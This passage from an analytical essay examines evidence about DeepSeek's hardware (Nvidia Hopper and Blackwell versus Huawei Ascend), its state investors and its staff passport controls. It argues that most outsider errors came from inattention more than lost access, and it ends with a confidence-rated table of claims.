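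A search in early March would have found at least five articles. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) only repeated the original story, and two of the others carried Reuters' reporting on the official. That leaves two accounts, which may overlap because the official could have been relying on the same people. Using the illustrative numbers above, a cautious assessor would have put the probability at 56 percent and a trusting one at 79 percent.

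When DeepSeek released V4 in April, some press coverage took the opposite position. Fortune wrote on the day of the release that DeepSeek said it had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend processors. Tom's Hardware wrote that DeepSeek had avoided the Nvidia supply chain entirely by training V4 on Ascend.

The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), supports a much narrower claim. DeepSeek designed a way to keep chips calculating while they exchange data, and wrote that it had validated this method on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. The speed-ups it reported are mostly for running a model rather than training one, and the code it published was for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek had also announced that V4-Pro would become cheaper once Huawei's new systems shipped in volume, which again concerns running the model. In May, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, checked the documents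 behind the 4,000 most popular models. It found that DeepSeek had not disclosed any training on Huawei's Ascend chips, although many outlets had reported such training.

*DeepSeek V4*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter that translates Chinese commentary, got this right within days. It drew on a Chinese blogger who had gone through the technical report and concluded that training still used Nvidia's system, while the model's design made it easier to run on Chinese chips. But it also said DeepSeek was limited to old Hopper chips, which later evidence contradicts.

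The evidence came from the model's trained weights, which can keep faint traces of the random numbers that the developer's software assigned them before training. The pattern of those numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026, reports a search of about 6 trillion combinations of starting number and layout for ones that reproduced the traces. V3 matched Hopper, and both versions of V4 matched Blackwell. For the smaller version, V4-Flash, the investigators repeated the match on a physical Blackwell chip and ruled out the one alternative they had identified, specially configured AMD chips.

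The matches are far too strong to be chance, but the method could have a systematic error. The best check for one is the method's record on models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right on all 24. A perfect score on 24 cases is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12 percent. On that pessimistic assumption, a Blackwell reading is about seven times more likely if the chip was a Blackwell than if it was not. This moves the cautious assessor's odds from 9:7 to 9:1, a probability of 90 percent. Other laboratories can repeat the test because the weights are public, and the probability would rise further if one of them got the same result.

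The test identifies the kind of chip on which DeepSeek created the starting weights. The same kind very likely did the training, but the test doesn't prove that or show where the chips were. Unemployment Labs estimates that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 of them, which is consistent with "several thousand" but equally consistent with a data centre in Malaysia or Inner Mongolia. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials worried in June that Chinese companies had been buying Blackwells through overseas subsidiaries, a gap in the rules that new guidance aimed to close. An assessor should therefore be more confident that DeepSeek used Blackwells than that anybody smuggled them.

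The Huawei error was a hasty misreading, but ChinaTalk's mistake about Hoppers had a different cause. DeepSeek had good reason to hide its newest chips, and no amount of reading in April would have revealed them. Lost access also explains why the route is still unknown, though even a large foreign press corps might have failed to get inside the building.

Another headline could cause the same confusion. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* reports that a group including Huawei has since further trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend chips. That is evidence about what Huawei's chips can do, but DeepSeek had already built and released the model.

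### Ties to the state

In 2025 outsiders used different evidence to reach opposite conclusions about DeepSeek. Its funding showed that it was a private company without state money. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party nevertheless called DeepSeek the party's "latest tool" in the subtitle of its April 2025 report.

State money did arrive later. Zhidongxi reports that government-backed investors supplied 2 percent of the first outside round and 27 percent of the second, and that five of them, including China Mobile and the insurer China Life, put in between 2 billion and 8 billion yuan each. A hurried reader could mistake the 27 percent in its headline for the state's stake in the company, which is nearer 5 percent. The state has supplied about 19 percent of all the outside money so far. All three figures can be used accurately, but an assessor who quotes one needs to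 say what it is a percentage of.

The investments also don't prove the committee right about 2025, since an investor who arrives in 2026 can't have directed the company a year earlier. Influence without shares is harder to trace. ChinaTalk argues that DeepSeek, more than any other laboratory, had to prove that Chinese chips were good enough. It cites a 36Kr report in which insiders blamed V4's delay partly on moving the training software from Nvidia to Ascend, and described a serious training failure in mid-2025. If officials asked for the move, that would be a stronger tie than a 5 percent stake. But Liang may have chosen it himself to prepare for when Nvidia chips ran out.

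Outsiders can misread the ownership figures, but they can't settle the larger question because they have lost access. The answer depends on conversations between Liang and officials, which no public record covers.

### Restrictions on staff

Later reports supported the March 2025 accounts of passport controls at DeepSeek and described travel controls at other companies too. The clearest error was in The Next Web, which gave the wrong starting date, apparently out of haste.

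Foreign coverage also paid more attention to whether engineers could leave China than to whether they were leaving DeepSeek. Fan Jialai, of the Shanghai news site The Paper, listed core staff who had gone to Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and the self-driving company DeepRoute.ai. An assessor who had read only about the passports might think the team was unable to leave DeepSeek, when rivals inside China were hiring its members.

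It is unclear how many employees handed in passports, whether the company still holds them and who gave the order. This is mainly a problem of access, because the people who know can't easily travel or talk.

### Closed sources or too few readers?

People who study China disagree about what most limits outsiders' knowledge of the country. Some blame closed sources, while others think that plenty of Chinese material is still open but too few people read it.

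Those who argue that access matters can point to the fall in the number of resident correspondents and to the way officials steer the rest towards technology showcases. Their best evidence is the kind of fact that never gets written down. Jane Perlez told Czin and Hass that in 2018 she heard early that Xi Jinping would abolish presidential term limits. When she rang an academic she knew to be a nationalist and told him, he was silent for a long time, then hung up. She concluded that the matter was serious and had taken even him by surprise. She could interpret his silence because she had known him for some time, and someone reading Chinese newspapers in Boston would not have known about it.

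DeepSeek is strong evidence for the view that the problem is inattention more than lost access. In November 2024, ChinaTalk published an English translation of a long interview that Liang had given to the Chinese outlet Waves. In it he said that DeepSeek's goal was artificial general intelligence, that it wasn't interested in making products, and that it was designing its own model architecture instead of copying Meta's. Investors who panicked in January 2025 could have read this two months earlier without knowing any Chinese. Taylor Loeb, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China, told The China Project in 2023 that disciplined researchers could get at anything that was online somewhere. Reading Chinese sources also takes less work now than it did then, and ChinaTalk's staff draft their translations with an AI model and edit the result.

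Most of the errors in the DeepSeek case point to a lack of attention rather than a lack of access. Public documents could have prevented the misunderstanding about V3's cost, the claim that V4 was trained on Huawei chips, and the wrong date for the passports. Only the mistake about Hoppers required information that wasn't yet public to correct. The documents on cost and Huawei were DeepSeek's own reports, in English, so the case is clearer evidence of careless reading than of a shortage of people who read Chinese.

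This count is also biased towards errors that come from careless reading, which are easy to discover because the documents that refute them are public. If outsiders are wrong about what officials told Liang, no public source will correct them, and the error won't be counted. The unanswered questions are a better guide to the effect of closed sources, and they support the argument that lost access matters. To learn how the Blackwells reached DeepSeek, who ordered the passport rule and whether officials pushed the company towards Ascend, outsiders depend on people who can't speak freely.

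The two positions also overlap more than they appear to. Much of the best open Chinese material exists because Chinese journalists had access. 36Kr's reporters talked to insiders about the failed training run, and foreigners then read their reporting. Foreigners can learn about office politics and funding this way, but they are less likely to learn about smuggling or government orders, because a Chinese outlet would take a serious risk by reporting on them. Loeb himself thought online research could never match research on the ground.

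For most questions about a developer, then, inattention is a more common problem than closed sources, and easier to fix. An assessor should read the company's own reports and the Chinese business press before blaming a lack of access. For questions about the state, or about anything illegal, more reading will soon stop helping, and the assessor should give a wide range.

### A form for stating findings

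Much of the trouble with DeepSeek began when a careful statement lost its qualifications as people repeated it. A short form with five fields makes that harder:

- **Claim.** One sentence that could turn out to be false. "DeepSeek has state ties" is too vague to check.
- **Channel.** The original source, and how the assessor reached it. If an article repeats another outlet, name the outlet that did the reporting.
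- **Date.** When the evidence dates from and, if different, when the assessor last checked it.
- **What could not be checked.** Include any search that came back empty, with a guess at how often it would have succeeded.
- **Confidence.** A rough percentage, which applies to the claim as worded and not to a stronger version of it.

The entries below apply the form to DeepSeek as of early December 2026. The percentages are judgements, and another assessor might reasonably differ by ten points.

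| Claim | Channel | Date | What could not be checked | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3's final training run would have cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, public | December 2024 | The amount of training text; the chip-hours, except through estimates | 85% |
| DeepSeek created V4-Flash's starting weights on Blackwell chips | Test of public weights by Unemployment Labs | 12 November 2026 | Whether another laboratory gets the same result | 95% |
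| Smugglers brought those chips into China | The Information, six unnamed people; Reuters, one unnamed official | December 2025 and February 2026 | The chips' location and seller; whether the sources overlap | 65% |
| State-backed investors own between 3 and 7 percent of DeepSeek | Company registry, through the Chinese press; The Information, through Zhidongxi | October and November 2026 | Owners of the smaller funds; side agreements | 80% |
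| Officials, not DeepSeek, ordered staff to hand in passports | Press reports with unnamed sources | March 2025 | Any written order; how many staff it covered | 50% |
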